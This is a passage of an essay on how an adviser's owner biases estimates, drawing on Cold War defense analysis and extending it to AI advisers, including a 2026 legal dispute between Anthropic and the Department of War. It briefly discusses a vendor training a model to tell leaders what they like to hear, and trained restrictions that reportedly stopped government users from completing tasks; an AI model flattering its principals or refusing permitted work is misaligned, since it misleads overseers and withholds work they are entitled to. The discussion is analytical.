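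Kent's team could also rerun its study of American survivors at a different exchange rate, but only after somebody noticed that the official rate was distorting the result. An AI adviser has the same weakness on a larger scale, because testers find only the assumptions they think to vary and nobody has a list of the rest. If asked, the model will probably produce a sensible list, but that list is also a generated answer and may leave out whatever shaped the original one. When McNamara wanted to know why the Army's figures on missile defense differed from Enthoven's, he could put the people responsible in a room. Officials who use an AI adviser can vary their own instructions and documents, but they can't call in the thousands of people who wrote and rated the text used to train the model.

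The results of such tests also go out of date. Carvão and colleagues warn that an update could narrow or widen the differences they measured, and the vendor may not announce what has changed. An analysis office's views also change when a new director arrives or staff leave, but people in the department know that this has happened. An agency that uses a model through a vendor's service may not know that the model has changed. Unless it has kept a record of the version and a set of old questions to repeat, it can't tell whether this year's budget comparison differs from last year's because the programs changed or because the model did.

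## How the owner's interests bend estimates and advice

RAND's analysts meant no harm when they left out the bomber crews, and the people who rated a language model's answers were probably not thinking about budgets. But an adviser's owner usually wants something, such as a bomber, a dam or a renewed contract. Weapon costs are a good place to look for the effect of those interests, because people can eventually compare the estimate with the actual cost.

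### Distortion, selection and conviction

An owner's wishes can influence an estimate in three ways. In deliberate distortion, the staff write down a number they know is wrong. In selection, every number is true, but the staff have picked the ones that suit the owner, or the owner has hired people who would. In honest conviction, the staff believe what suits the owner.

It is often hard to tell which has happened. The Bureau of Reclamation kept its old cost figures for the Marble Canyon dam when the assumed load factor (average output as a share of capacity) fell from 80% to 50%. Schlesinger didn't calculate how much this mattered, but a dam costs about the same to build however much it runs. At 50% it generates five-eighths as much electricity as at 80%, so each kilowatt-hour costs about 60% more. The higher cost might have been justified, because the bureau now meant to use the dam for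 "firming power", which fills in when other sources fall short and can be worth more per kilowatt-hour. But the bureau's receptive audience in Congress never asked for a justification, so nobody knew whether the dam was still worth building.

Schlesinger thought that this kind of audience was common. Senior officials may accept an analysis uncritically if they like its conclusion, and they question the data closely only if they don't. That is enough to bias a study even when the analysts are honest. Suppose they make 20 mistakes, ten in the dam's favor and ten against it. Reviewers who want the dam correct only the ten against it, so the mistakes left in the finished study all favor the dam.

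Schlesinger found a clearer case of selection at the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission wanted to keep running three uranium enrichment plants, although the military no longer needed their output. It argued that power reactors would strain the country's enrichment capacity around 1980, so it should enrich uranium early and store it. Schlesinger pointed out that this made sense only if enrichment would cost at least twice as much by then, since money doubles in about 15 years at 5% interest. Yet engineers were improving the technology, and the Commission itself kept insisting that electricity, a main cost of enrichment, would get cheaper.

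Owners also select the staff, whose interests affect what they propose. Schlesinger suspected that small sums spent on sawmill research would do more for the country than much larger sums spent on growing trees. But the Forest Service's professional foresters cared more about timber than lumber, so they were unlikely to propose such research.

He considered honest conviction the most damaging form of bias because it is hard to correct for. A superior who suspects a lie can look for the true figure, but people who sincerely believe a biased estimate aren't hiding a better one. Their colleagues may also share their view and confirm it. Opposing biases worried him less, since each side will criticize the other, but he thought biases reinforced each other all too often.

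This ranking is a judgment, and his own paper gives some reason to doubt it. He also called deliberate distortion a "dominant feature" of bureaucratic life, and he admitted that in practice one can't separate it from conviction, recruitment and poor information. Distortion may be more common and conviction more harmful, but he had no way to measure either.

### What a weapon will cost

In the American Heritage interview, Enthoven said that "the game" was to understate a weapon's cost to sell it, by telling Congress it would cost a billion dollars "when you know it will cost ten billion".

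The game works because a started program is hard to stop, even for someone who reasons well. Suppose a bomber is worth $8 billion to the country and will cost $10 billion, so a well-informed Secretary would refuse it. The Air Force tells him it will cost $6 billion, and he approves it. When the true cost comes out, the Air Force has already spent $4 billion. Finishing the bomber will cost another $6 billion, which is less than the $8 billion it is worth, so he should now finish a program he should not have approved.

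Congress had tried to prevent this in 1956 with a law that required five-year cost estimates for new programs. In 1967, Schlesinger reported that everyone ignored it. McNamara tried to make the contractor bear the risk instead. For the C-5A transport aircraft, the department agreed in advance on one price for development and production, with allowances for inflation. Lockheed won with a bid far below what the aircraft cost to build and, according to Enthoven, expected to renegotiate. When the department held it to the contract, Lockheed faced huge losses, and the defense industry campaigned successfully for a return to contracts that cover whatever the work costs. Enthoven thought Boeing had lost the competition by bidding more honestly. Boeing then built the 747, an aircraft of similar size, with its own money and for about what it had estimated. Enthoven was defending his own department's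 policy, but the comparison suggests that Lockheed could have known the C-5A would cost more than it bid.

Another remedy is an independent cost estimate, made by analysts outside the sponsoring service. They typically break the weapon into parts, such as the airframe, engines and software, and look up what similar parts cost on earlier programs. They adjust for differences in size, complexity and quantity, add the costs of testing, spare parts and decades of operation, and allow for what might go wrong. CAPE keeps a database of contractors' actual costs from about 850 weapons programs for this purpose.

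Many of these steps call for judgment, and a sponsor's hopes influence that judgment. In a hypothetical program, the first aircraft costs $200 million, and the cost per aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the number built doubles. If the Air Force assumes a 20% fall, it will estimate that the 64th aircraft costs $52 million. If it assumes 10%, as the record of earlier aircraft suggests, the estimate is $106 million. An engineer who believes in the program can choose 20% without meaning to mislead anyone.

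McNamara's staff made their own cost estimates for the B-70 bomber and for missile defense, and both were considerably higher than the service's. Enthoven didn't say by how much, but he explained that the Secretary needed to know the cost because a weapon that is a good deal at $5 billion may be a very bad one at $40 billion. The higher estimate for the B-70 also strengthened the staff's existing case against the bomber, which they thought was too vulnerable on the ground.

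Cost growth by itself does not show that the sponsor lied. Suppose two services each propose an aircraft that will cost $10 billion, and their honest estimates are $8 billion and $12 billion. The Secretary approves the one with the lower estimate, and its cost grows by 25%. A department that favors low estimates will see its programs overrun on average even if every estimator is honest.

### The record since 2009

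The best-known evidence for independent cost estimates comes from the Department of Defense, which owns CAPE, the office that makes them. In its 2023 report to Congress, the Office of the Secretary of Defense compared major programs that passed Milestone B, the decision that begins full development, before and after the 2009 act that created CAPE. Median cost growth was 27% among programs approved in the ten years before the act and 3% among those approved in the ten years after it. The overruns large enough that the Nunn-McCurdy law requires the department to report them to Congress also fell, from 6.25 to 2.27 a year.

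CAPE may not have caused all of this improvement, because the programs in the later group were younger. By the end of 2022, a program from the middle of the earlier decade had been running for about 18 years, and one from the middle of the later decade for only about eight. If costs grew at a constant annual rate and were up 27% after 18 years, they would have been up about 11% after eight. Age could therefore explain much of the improvement, though not all of it under this assumption. However, overruns don't grow at a constant rate, and the report's text does not state whether it compared programs at the same age.

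The report credits both better estimates and policies adopted after 2009. Congress also opened new routes for buying weapons, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of program. A median gives little information about the largest programs, which take much of the money. A better test would compare similar programs at the same age and under similar budgets.

Lower cost growth doesn't mean cheaper weapons. If a weapon ends up costing $12.7 billion, its cost has grown by 27% from a first estimate of $10 billion, but by about 3% from a first estimate of $12.3 billion. The higher estimate is still valuable because it gives the Secretary a better idea of what the weapon will cost, but an office judged by cost growth could also look good by padding its estimates.

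The median gap between CAPE's estimates and the services' fell from 6.9% to 2.1%, which the report counts as progress. The services may have become more realistic, or both sides may now use the same data and methods and so make the same mistakes, which is the mutual reinforcement that worried Schlesinger. Only comparing the estimates with final costs can show which explanation is right.

CAPE also has an interest in showing that it is useful. The report says that the office has no "vested interest in specific programmatic outcomes", which is plausible for a particular ship or missile, but the report also lists more than $16 billion in savings from contracts that buy several years' production at once. It measures these savings against CAPE's own estimate of what yearly contracts would have cost, so a higher estimate produces larger savings.

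The department could use even criticism of its analysis to argue for a larger staff. The report cites the National Defense Strategy Commission's 2018 finding that the department lacked the analytic ability to connect its objectives with its programs and resources, and it attributes gaps in CAPE's work to years of staff cuts. That explanation may well be right, but the department had obvious reasons to prefer it to one that blamed the analysts.

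### RAND and the Navy's submarine

Advisers sometimes tell their owners things the owners don't want to hear. In the late 1950s the Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that competed with bombers for the nuclear mission. Enthoven recalled that RAND, in one study, told the Air Force in effect that Polaris was a good weapon and that the Air Force shouldn't fight it. He credited General LeMay and other Air Force leaders with allowing the analysts so much freedom.

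But RAND kept its advice confidential in return for the Air Force's tolerance, as Enthoven later saw. The analysts didn't talk to the press, the Army or the Navy, and even in the Air Force, few people outside headquarters saw their work. The Navy could not quote RAND in support of its submarine, and neither could a member of Congress who had to choose between the submarine and a bomber.

Confidentiality probably helped make the candor possible. A finding in favor of a rival does an owner little harm if the rival never hears about it, and may even help the owner decide which fights to avoid. So the Air Force got honest advice that did not benefit the President, Congress or the Navy. This changed in 1961, when Enthoven and others went to work for the Secretary of Defense and used what they had learned against the B-70. Enthoven remembered that both the Air Force and the analysts were surprised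 to find themselves on opposite sides.

Enthoven was sympathetic to RAND, his old employer, and one study can't show how often its staff held back. But the earlier study that recommended cheap bombers to a service that wanted advanced ones supports his account. A service with its own AI adviser could easily recreate the arrangement by getting frank answers in private and forwarding only the ones it likes.

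### What a biased adviser can credibly say

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model in which an adviser's aims differ slightly from those of the person advised. The adviser knows the truth, can say anything without penalty, and offers no proof.

Suppose the right amount to spend on a program, t, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $10 billion. Only the adviser knows t. The Secretary wants to spend t, while the adviser wants the Secretary to spend t + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between what the Secretary spends and what that person wants spent. If b = 0.05, the adviser always wants to spend $500 million too much.

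Exact advice doesn't work even with such a small bias. If the Secretary believed every figure, an adviser who knew the right amount was $4 billion would say $4.5 billion. A Secretary who expected this would subtract $500 million. The adviser would then say $5 billion, and so on, until the figures meant nothing.

Vague advice can work if the adviser says only "low", "middle" or "high" and the Secretary responds to each word with the average of the amounts it might mean. The adviser will use the words honestly only if, at the border between two ranges, he likes both responses equally well. This requires each range to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. The three widths, w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, must add up to 1, so w is 0.133 and the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

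| Message | What it tells the Secretary | What he spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The right amount is below $1.33 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Middle | It is between $1.33 and $4.67 billion | $3 billion |
| High | It is above $4.67 billion | $7.33 billion |

If the right amount is $4.67 billion, the adviser wants $5.17 billion, which is $2.17 billion away from both $3 billion and $7.33 billion, so he has no reason to exaggerate. Four messages don't fit because their widths would have to be at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. If the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages don't fit, and the Secretary learns nothing.

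The "high" range is the widest, so the Secretary learns least from a recommendation that matches what the adviser is known to want. A service is easier to believe when it asks for a small program than a large one.

The Secretary might do even better by letting the adviser decide. His typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $2.9 billion with no advice and about $1.3 billion with the three messages. If he hands over the decision, the error falls to $500 million, the amount by which the adviser always overspends. A busy Secretary therefore has a good reason to accept his staff's proposals, as long as their bias really is small.

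In the model, the Secretary knows the size of the bias, has only one adviser and can't check the adviser's claims. An independent estimate gives the Secretary a second source and a way to check the first, and a service that expects such a check has less to gain from exaggerating.

The model also qualifies Schlesinger's view of honest conviction. It implies that conviction does more harm than calculation only if nobody knows how large the bias is. An adviser who sincerely believes that the right amount is $4.5 billion when it is $4 billion will say $4.5 billion. A Secretary who knew the size of the bias could subtract $500 million and have the exact answer, which he can never get from the calculating adviser. The size is often unknown, but for weapon costs, decades of bills give the department some idea of how optimistic a service tends to be.

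Few such records exist for AI advisers. An AI adviser can give an exact figure whenever a user asks, but the figure's precision is no evidence that it is reliable. Even if the model has no aims of its own, its owner can slant the advice by rerunning the model with different documents and forwarding only the answer the owner prefers.

### The vendor's interests

The vendor of an AI adviser keeps some of an owner's powers after the sale. It wants to keep the customer, earn more from it, and protect its own reputation with other customers. It can pursue these aims by making it hard for the customer to leave, setting the terms of use, and training new versions.

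Lock-in usually comes from the cost of switching. Suppose an agency would have to spend $5 million to retest its software and retrain its staff for a rival model, and contracts last two years. The current vendor can then charge up to $2.5 million a year more than the rival before the agency gains by switching. The vendor also gains if the agency builds more of its work around the model, even where the work doesn't need the model.

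A vendor that depends on a few large contracts has a reason to please whoever renews them. It might train its model to tell the agency's leaders what they like to hear, which would serve the owner but not Congress or the President. There is no public evidence that a vendor has done this for the Pentagon. The dispute described next began when a vendor refused to do what the owner wanted.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

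American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the dispute by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

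In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's AI strategy required similar wording in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The department argued that a private company should not decide what the military may do within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him he would have to call them in real time for an exception, but an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds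 to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to one that takes on critical work and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose, so its reasons were not only technical.

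Anthropic's case was stronger on reliability than on surveillance. It knew the model's failures well, but on surveillance it was filling a gap in the law that Congress could fill. The department had a strong point about operations that depend on a model, but "lawful" is a less independent limit than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers usually interpret the law first.

On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that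 no military contractor could do any business with it. Both gave the department up to six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it is hard for an agency to stop using a vendor's product even when it considers the vendor dangerous.

Michael wrote the justification afterward, in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, and that the model might contain hidden biases. The department's regulations call for the Under Secretary for Intelligence to make such an assessment. Michael explained that his office had taken over the work on AI because of its expertise and a reorganization. But the department was still relying on its own negotiator to judge how dangerous the other side was, as if a service had made the only cost estimate for its own bomber. Two days after the memo, he wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close"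 on a draft contract.

Congress learned little from the process. The law required the department to tell the relevant committees which less drastic measures it had considered and why they wouldn't work. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth said only that none were reasonably available.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had punished it for criticizing official views, without first giving it a hearing. The evidence about updates mattered in this case. A model on the department's classified systems doesn't change until a new one replaces it, and the department and its contractors test each replacement first. Anthropic can't see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other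 AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had ample support for excluding Claude. Anthropic admitted that it trained restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, which is a lawful reason, and not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

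The courts disagreed partly about how much weight to give the same events. Judge Lin noted that health officials had run into refusals in 2025 because they were using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix this. As for the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned how another company's software used Claude, but Amodei then told the department he had no objection.

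The laws also define the risk differently. The one at issue in California refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person". A vendor that trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the second definition more easily. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words described different threats.

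A limit in a contract is easier to deal with than one in the model's training. The department could read the two prohibitions, argue about them and choose another vendor. A contract for "all lawful uses" would not have removed any tendencies Claude had acquired in training, and every other vendor's model has such tendencies too. After this dispute, a vendor may be less willing to put its doubts in writing.

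The dispute depends on American law, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks it could not have taken this form in Europe. The dispute is also unresolved. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

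## How rival agencies answer with analysts of their own

The military services could not get rid of McNamara's analysts the way the Pentagon could stop using Anthropic's model when it disliked the terms, because McNamara approved the services' budgets. During the 1960s, the services instead withheld or shaped their data, attacked the analysts' standing, learned to argue in the analysts' terms, and built their own analysis offices. These responses are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, though the Navy was doing several of them at once by 1963.

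### Four responses

In 1961 McNamara had to decide whether to demand every study anyone in the department produced. Enthoven advised against it because he expected the services to put so much pressure on their own analysts that no unbiased study would survive. McNamara demanded the studies anyway and told his staff that keeping them honest was their job. But he could not force people to be helpful, and no Secretary could replace everyone in the Navy. In *Organizational Structures and Planning*, Schlesinger (1967) warned that very large organizations contain "pockets of bureaucratic resistance" that can frustrate a policy by quietly failing to cooperate.

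A service could also submit a study that left out whatever hurt its case. Enthoven remembered a 1961 Navy briefing that started with the targets in the Soviet Union and worked back to the number of Polaris submarines the country needed. It never mentioned the Air Force, which then commanded most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons. If, hypothetically, the Air Force already covered 700 of 1,000 targets, the Navy's method would still call for enough submarines to cover all 1,000, more than three times as many as the remaining 300 required.

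The Army's case for missile defense left out the Soviet reaction in a subtler way. Army analysts took their projection of the future Soviet force from the official national intelligence estimates, which assumed that the United States would have no missile defense. Nobody falsified anything, and a reader could go through masses of Army papers without seeing the assumption stated.

The services and their friends in Congress also attacked the analysts themselves. The OSD Historical Office's history of weapons buying titles its section on 1965 to 1968 "'Systems Analysis' Becomes a Fighting Term". Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, told senators in 1968 that the analysts' job was to get cheaper weapons, not better ones. This was unfair to their method, which can recommend the more expensive weapon. Schlesinger had a more careful version of the same worry.

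Attacking the analysts won few budget arguments, so the services also learned to argue as they did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* reports that OSD's papers listed the approved program, the version the service preferred, the Joint Chiefs' recommendation and other possibilities, each with a forecast of forces for years ahead. A service without numbers for its own version would have been at a disadvantage.

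The services needed staff to produce those numbers. The Navy had employed civilian scientists since World War II, and in 1962 it combined its main research groups into the Center for Naval Analyses. In 1966 it added a systems analysis division to the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations to prepare and defend the Navy's programs. The Army had set up a Strategy and Tactics Analysis Group in the early 1960s, mainly for war games and studies of campaigns. In 1973 it merged this group with part of another command to form the Concepts Analysis Agency, now the Center for Army Analysis, which worked out what forces the Army needed. For years the agency concentrated on a possible war in Germany, and a study could take nine to eighteen months.

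The Air Force already had a Studies and Analysis office when its chief of staff, General John McConnell, put Glenn Kent in charge of it in 1968. Kent had earlier counted American survivors for the Pentagon's research director. In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, he recalls McConnell asking for someone who would tell him what he should hear, not what he wanted to hear. Kent cut back the computer models and canceled or redirected studies that would take a year or two to produce results. He offered a transfer to anyone who disliked this, and more than a third of the staff of about 40 accepted. He held "murder sessions" in which lieutenants could contradict colonels, and sometimes read out a doubtful statement to see whether anyone would object.

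So the Air Force's analysts served their chief partly by finding the weaknesses in his case before OSD did. Kent still did not consider them neutral. He wrote that each service's analysis was tinged with its own color, such as green or deep blue, that OSD's came out purple, and that the Joint Chiefs' came out black because it had passed through every filter. He wrote that whatever objectivity the services achieved came from "fear of rebuttal". He thought OSD and the research institutes were biased too, because people who disagreed with them reviewed their work less often.

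### The nuclear carrier

The best-documented contest between a service's analysis and OSD's was over how to power the aircraft carrier CVA-67, later named the *John F. Kennedy*. The sources disagree about how it began. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy Nuclear Carrier Questions* (1994), the Navy's civilian head, Fred Korth, and its senior officer, Admiral George Anderson, asked for oil-burning engines in early 1962 because nuclear power would have added a third to a half to the price and they wanted more experience with the first nuclear surface ships. Supporters of nuclear power later told Congress that the Navy had wanted a nuclear ship from the start and that McNamara had talked it out of one. In either case, Congress authorized an oil-burning carrier.

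Rickover reopened the question in December 1962. The first nuclear carrier, the *Enterprise*, needed eight reactors, but he now had a four-reactor design that would fit in the space for CVA-67's engines. *A3W*, an account named after the reactor, describes how he gathered support from the Atomic Energy Commission and from officers such as Admiral John Hayward. Hayward argued that an oil-burning carrier could fight for three and a half days on the munitions it carried, and the *Enterprise* for a week. (In his memoirs he admitted that the *Enterprise* had many problems, including difficulty maintaining its propulsion system.) By January 1963, Korth had changed sides and was asking for nuclear power.

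McNamara wanted to know how nuclear power would affect the whole fleet, including how many escorts, supply ships and carrier groups it would need. In April the Navy sent the analysis it had and proposed that all major warships of 8,000 tons or more be nuclear-powered. McNamara rejected the analysis as insufficient for a proposal that would add more than $600 million to shipbuilding over five years. He agreed that nuclear ships were better if one ignored the cost, but he wanted to know whether they were worth what the Navy and the rest of the government would have to give up for them.

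The Navy spent the summer preparing an answer in McNamara's own terms. In September Korth reported that five nuclear carriers could do the work of six conventional ones. McNamara was still not convinced, and on October 9 he told Korth to build the ship with oil-burning engines.

Much of the dispute was over which costs to count. McNamara compared construction costs, which were $440 million for a nuclear carrier and $280 million for a conventional one, a difference of 57%. The Navy compared the cost of owning the carrier and its aircraft for 25 to 30 years, and found a difference of 3%. Both figures can be right, because an extra $160 million is a small share of the combined cost of the ship, its crews, its fuel and decades of aircraft.

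The Navy's ratio of five to six provides a test of both figures. If five nuclear carriers replace six conventional ones, nuclear power saves money as long as each nuclear carrier costs less than 20% more than a conventional one.

| | Five nuclear carriers | Six conventional carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction only | $2.20 billion | $1.68 billion |
| Lifetime cost, with one conventional carrier and its aircraft = 1 | 5.15 | 6 |

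The nuclear fleet costs about 31% more to build but 14% less over its lifetime. Lifetime cost is the better measure for a permanent fleet, so the Navy had the stronger argument here, provided that its ratio was right and that it would actually give up the sixth carrier. The plan McNamara left in 1968 still had 15 attack carriers, as many as his 1963 plan, although four were now to be nuclear. If the number of carriers doesn't fall, nuclear power adds 3% to the lifetime cost.

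The Navy's allies took the matter to Congress. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, held hearings on October 30, while McNamara was in Saigon. Harold Brown, the research director, was the only witness from OSD, and he admitted that he had at first favored nuclear power. When McNamara appeared two weeks later, Pastore asked which ship he would choose if Congress gave him the money for either. McNamara said he would ask for the price of the nuclear carrier, build the conventional one and spend the difference on something else.

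The committee reported that the added cost of nuclear power was minor. It called McNamara's arguments "misleading", "illogical" and "exaggerated", among other things, according to Time's *Defense*. But the committee had no direct authority over shipbuilding. None of a dozen bills favoring nuclear propulsion passed in 1964, and the *Kennedy* burned oil. A speaker in the Congressional Record (1965) still used the 3% figure to argue against "obsolete, second-best ships".

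McNamara then changed his mind about the carriers that came after the *Kennedy* (CVA-67). The next one, the *Nimitz*, was nuclear, with two reactors instead of the four proposed for the *Kennedy* and a much smaller crew than the *Enterprise*. Defense Media Network describes using fewer reactors as the key to a simpler power plant. The purchase price alone can't have persuaded him, because by 1968 the estimate for the *Nimitz* had risen to almost twice what the *Kennedy* cost. The better design, the Navy's lifetime figures and steady pressure from Congress probably all contributed, but the record doesn't show how much each mattered.

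Later reviewers did not settle the argument either. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Or Conventional Power For Surface Combatant Ships?* that nobody could measure the relative cost-effectiveness of nuclear ships. Its *Navy Aircraft Carriers* (1998) found that both nuclear and conventional carriers had met the country's needs. Flight International reported that GAO estimated 50-year costs of $22 billion for a nuclear carrier and $14 billion for a conventional one. The 57% difference matches the Navy's by coincidence, since GAO used later ships and a different list of costs.

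The rivalry improved the analysis. It forced the Navy to say how many conventional carriers a nuclear one was worth, and it drew attention to lifetime costs when the Secretary had emphasized the price of construction. Rickover raised a deeper objection about escort ships. He argued that if the same money buys many conventional ships or fewer nuclear ones, an analyst is comparing two different capabilities rather than two ways of getting the same one. A better estimate can't resolve that objection, because somebody has to decide which capability the country needs.

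### Vietnam

OSD could check what a ship cost in the carrier dispute, but in Vietnam the military command produced most of the figures Washington used to judge its performance. The American strategy in 1966 and 1967 was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Units counted the enemy dead themselves, and those that reported more looked more successful. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed the generals who had commanded there, 61% said that the body counts were often inflated.

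A 30% error in the count of enemy dead can reverse the conclusion about who is winning. Suppose the command reports 10,000 enemy dead a month and the enemy can replace 8,000. The enemy's army then shrinks by 2,000 a month and will eventually lose. But if three in ten of the reported dead were civilians or did not exist, the enemy lost only 7,000, and its army is growing by 1,000 a month.

The command also estimated the size of the enemy force. In 1967 CIA analysts thought the total, including part-time militia, might be around half a million. The command had been reporting progress and wanted to keep the published figure below 300,000. The agencies eventually agreed to leave the militia out of the total. Many militia members were poorly armed, which was a reason to exclude them, but they also laid mines and booby traps that killed Americans.

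American advisers graded thousands of hamlets every month, from A for secure to E for contested, under the Hamlet Evaluation System. An adviser who gave his district low grades was also reporting on his own work. Robert Komer ran the pacification program that used these grades. *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (Komer, 1972), his later study for RAND, argues that each of the institutions involved mostly did what it already knew how to do.

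Enthoven's staff had little part in running the war. In his last weeks in office he said he wanted analysis extended to military operations, where it "doesn't come in at all now, or doesn't come in very much". His office could do more about supplies. In 1966 he flew about once a month to the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii to check claims that bombs were running short. Bomb factories kept records, so he could compare what the command wanted with what it had and used, but he had no similar way to check the number of enemy dead.

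From 1967, however, his office published a regular *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, whose articles the U.S. Department of Defense (1975) later collected in a 2,793-page compilation. The analysts mostly reworked the command's own data, and sometimes drew conclusions that the command had not. In a sample of firefights from 1966, for instance, they found that the enemy had started about four in five. If the enemy could choose when to fight, it could also limit its losses, so sending more American troops might not increase those losses much. This undermined the strategy even if the body count was accurate.

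The Joint Chiefs wanted the report kept inside OSD, arguing that it spread misleading information to other agencies and to commanders in the field. They had a point, because analysts in Washington could easily misread statistics from districts they had never seen. The report continued to circulate, and officers could send in corrections. But it was one publication by a small office, and it depended on the command it criticized for its facts. As long as the command controlled the data collection, it could resist the report without analysts of its own.

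### Was this only American?

Britain is a useful test because its services also competed for one budget but had no Congress to appeal to. Hobkirk (1983), a retired Ministry of Defence official, compares the two countries in *The Politics of Defence Budgeting*. He found that British governments did not debate such decisions publicly in advance or discuss them much outside the departments concerned.

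In 1965 and 1966 the Royal Navy wanted a new aircraft carrier, and the Royal Air Force wanted to do the same work with American F-111 bombers based on land. Hobkirk repeats an accusation by Admiral Sir Frank Hopkins that one study placed Australia 600 miles northwest of its true position to bring certain targets within the F-111's range. Hopkins was on the losing side, so he isn't a neutral witness. The government canceled the carrier in February 1966, and the minister for the Navy and its senior admiral resigned.

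British and American agencies therefore both shape data, but the American way of appealing a defeat is partly distinctive. Rickover could take his case to a friendly committee, while the British admiral's most visible form of protest was to leave. Britain also did much of its analysis in one central establishment, so its services had less reason to build large competing offices. They remained rivals even so, and Hobkirk notes that the Royal Navy managed to reverse some of the surface fleet cuts the government announced in 1981.

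### When rivalry corrects bias

Rowen's 1966 paper *Bargaining and Analysis in Government* argued that good policy needs groups that challenge each other, and that this "doesn't work well if left to chance". Rowen, who had earlier written with Enthoven, was by then a senior official in the President's budget bureau. His example was the 1950s debate over whether the Soviets had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States. It shows that rivals can correct each other's answers and still neglect a more important question, since the participants argued about the numbers and hardly discussed how many of the weapons would survive an attack.

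The political scientist Alexander George proposed a way for a President to organize the challenge, which he called multiple advocacy. The President's staff makes sure that advocates from different parts of the government can present their cases in a structured debate, and the President then decides. He neither suppresses disagreement nor leaves the agencies to bargain among themselves. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George 1972) sets three main conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, analysts, skill in argument and access to the President. Someone at the top has to watch over the debate and correct imbalances. There must also be enough time. George expected the system to come under most strain in a crisis, when a President needs it most, because time is short.

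George also had an example of rivals who failed to compete. Only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialized in them. Yet according to a study by I. M. Destler that George cites, the issue did not reach the President for years, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political consequences of raising it. It reached him only after the Nixon White House ordered a review, and Nixon then renounced the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of the 1960s likewise backed one another's requirements instead of competing.

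*Advocates* (1999), by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why a Secretary might use advocates instead of asking one neutral office to study both sides. Suppose a Secretary is considering whether to buy more carriers, buy fewer, or leave the number alone. There may be good evidence for more and, separately, good evidence for fewer. If he sees both or neither, he leaves the number alone. Looking for either kind costs $1 million and succeeds 30% of the time. He can't tell how hard anyone has looked, so he can only reward people according to what he decides.

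If one office does both searches, the Secretary has to reward it only when the number changes, because otherwise it could collect the reward without searching. One search has a 30% chance of changing the number. A second search raises the chance only to 42%, because it may find evidence for the other side that cancels the first finding. For those 12 extra percentage points to cover the second search's $1 million cost, the reward must be at least $8.3 million. The Secretary then pays an average of $3.5 million for $2 million of work.

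If he gives each side to a different office and rewards the one whose side wins, each wins with probability

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

and a reward of $4.8 million is enough. He now pays $2 million on average, the bare cost of the work. Advocates are cheaper because neither of them is looking for evidence that would spoil his own success.

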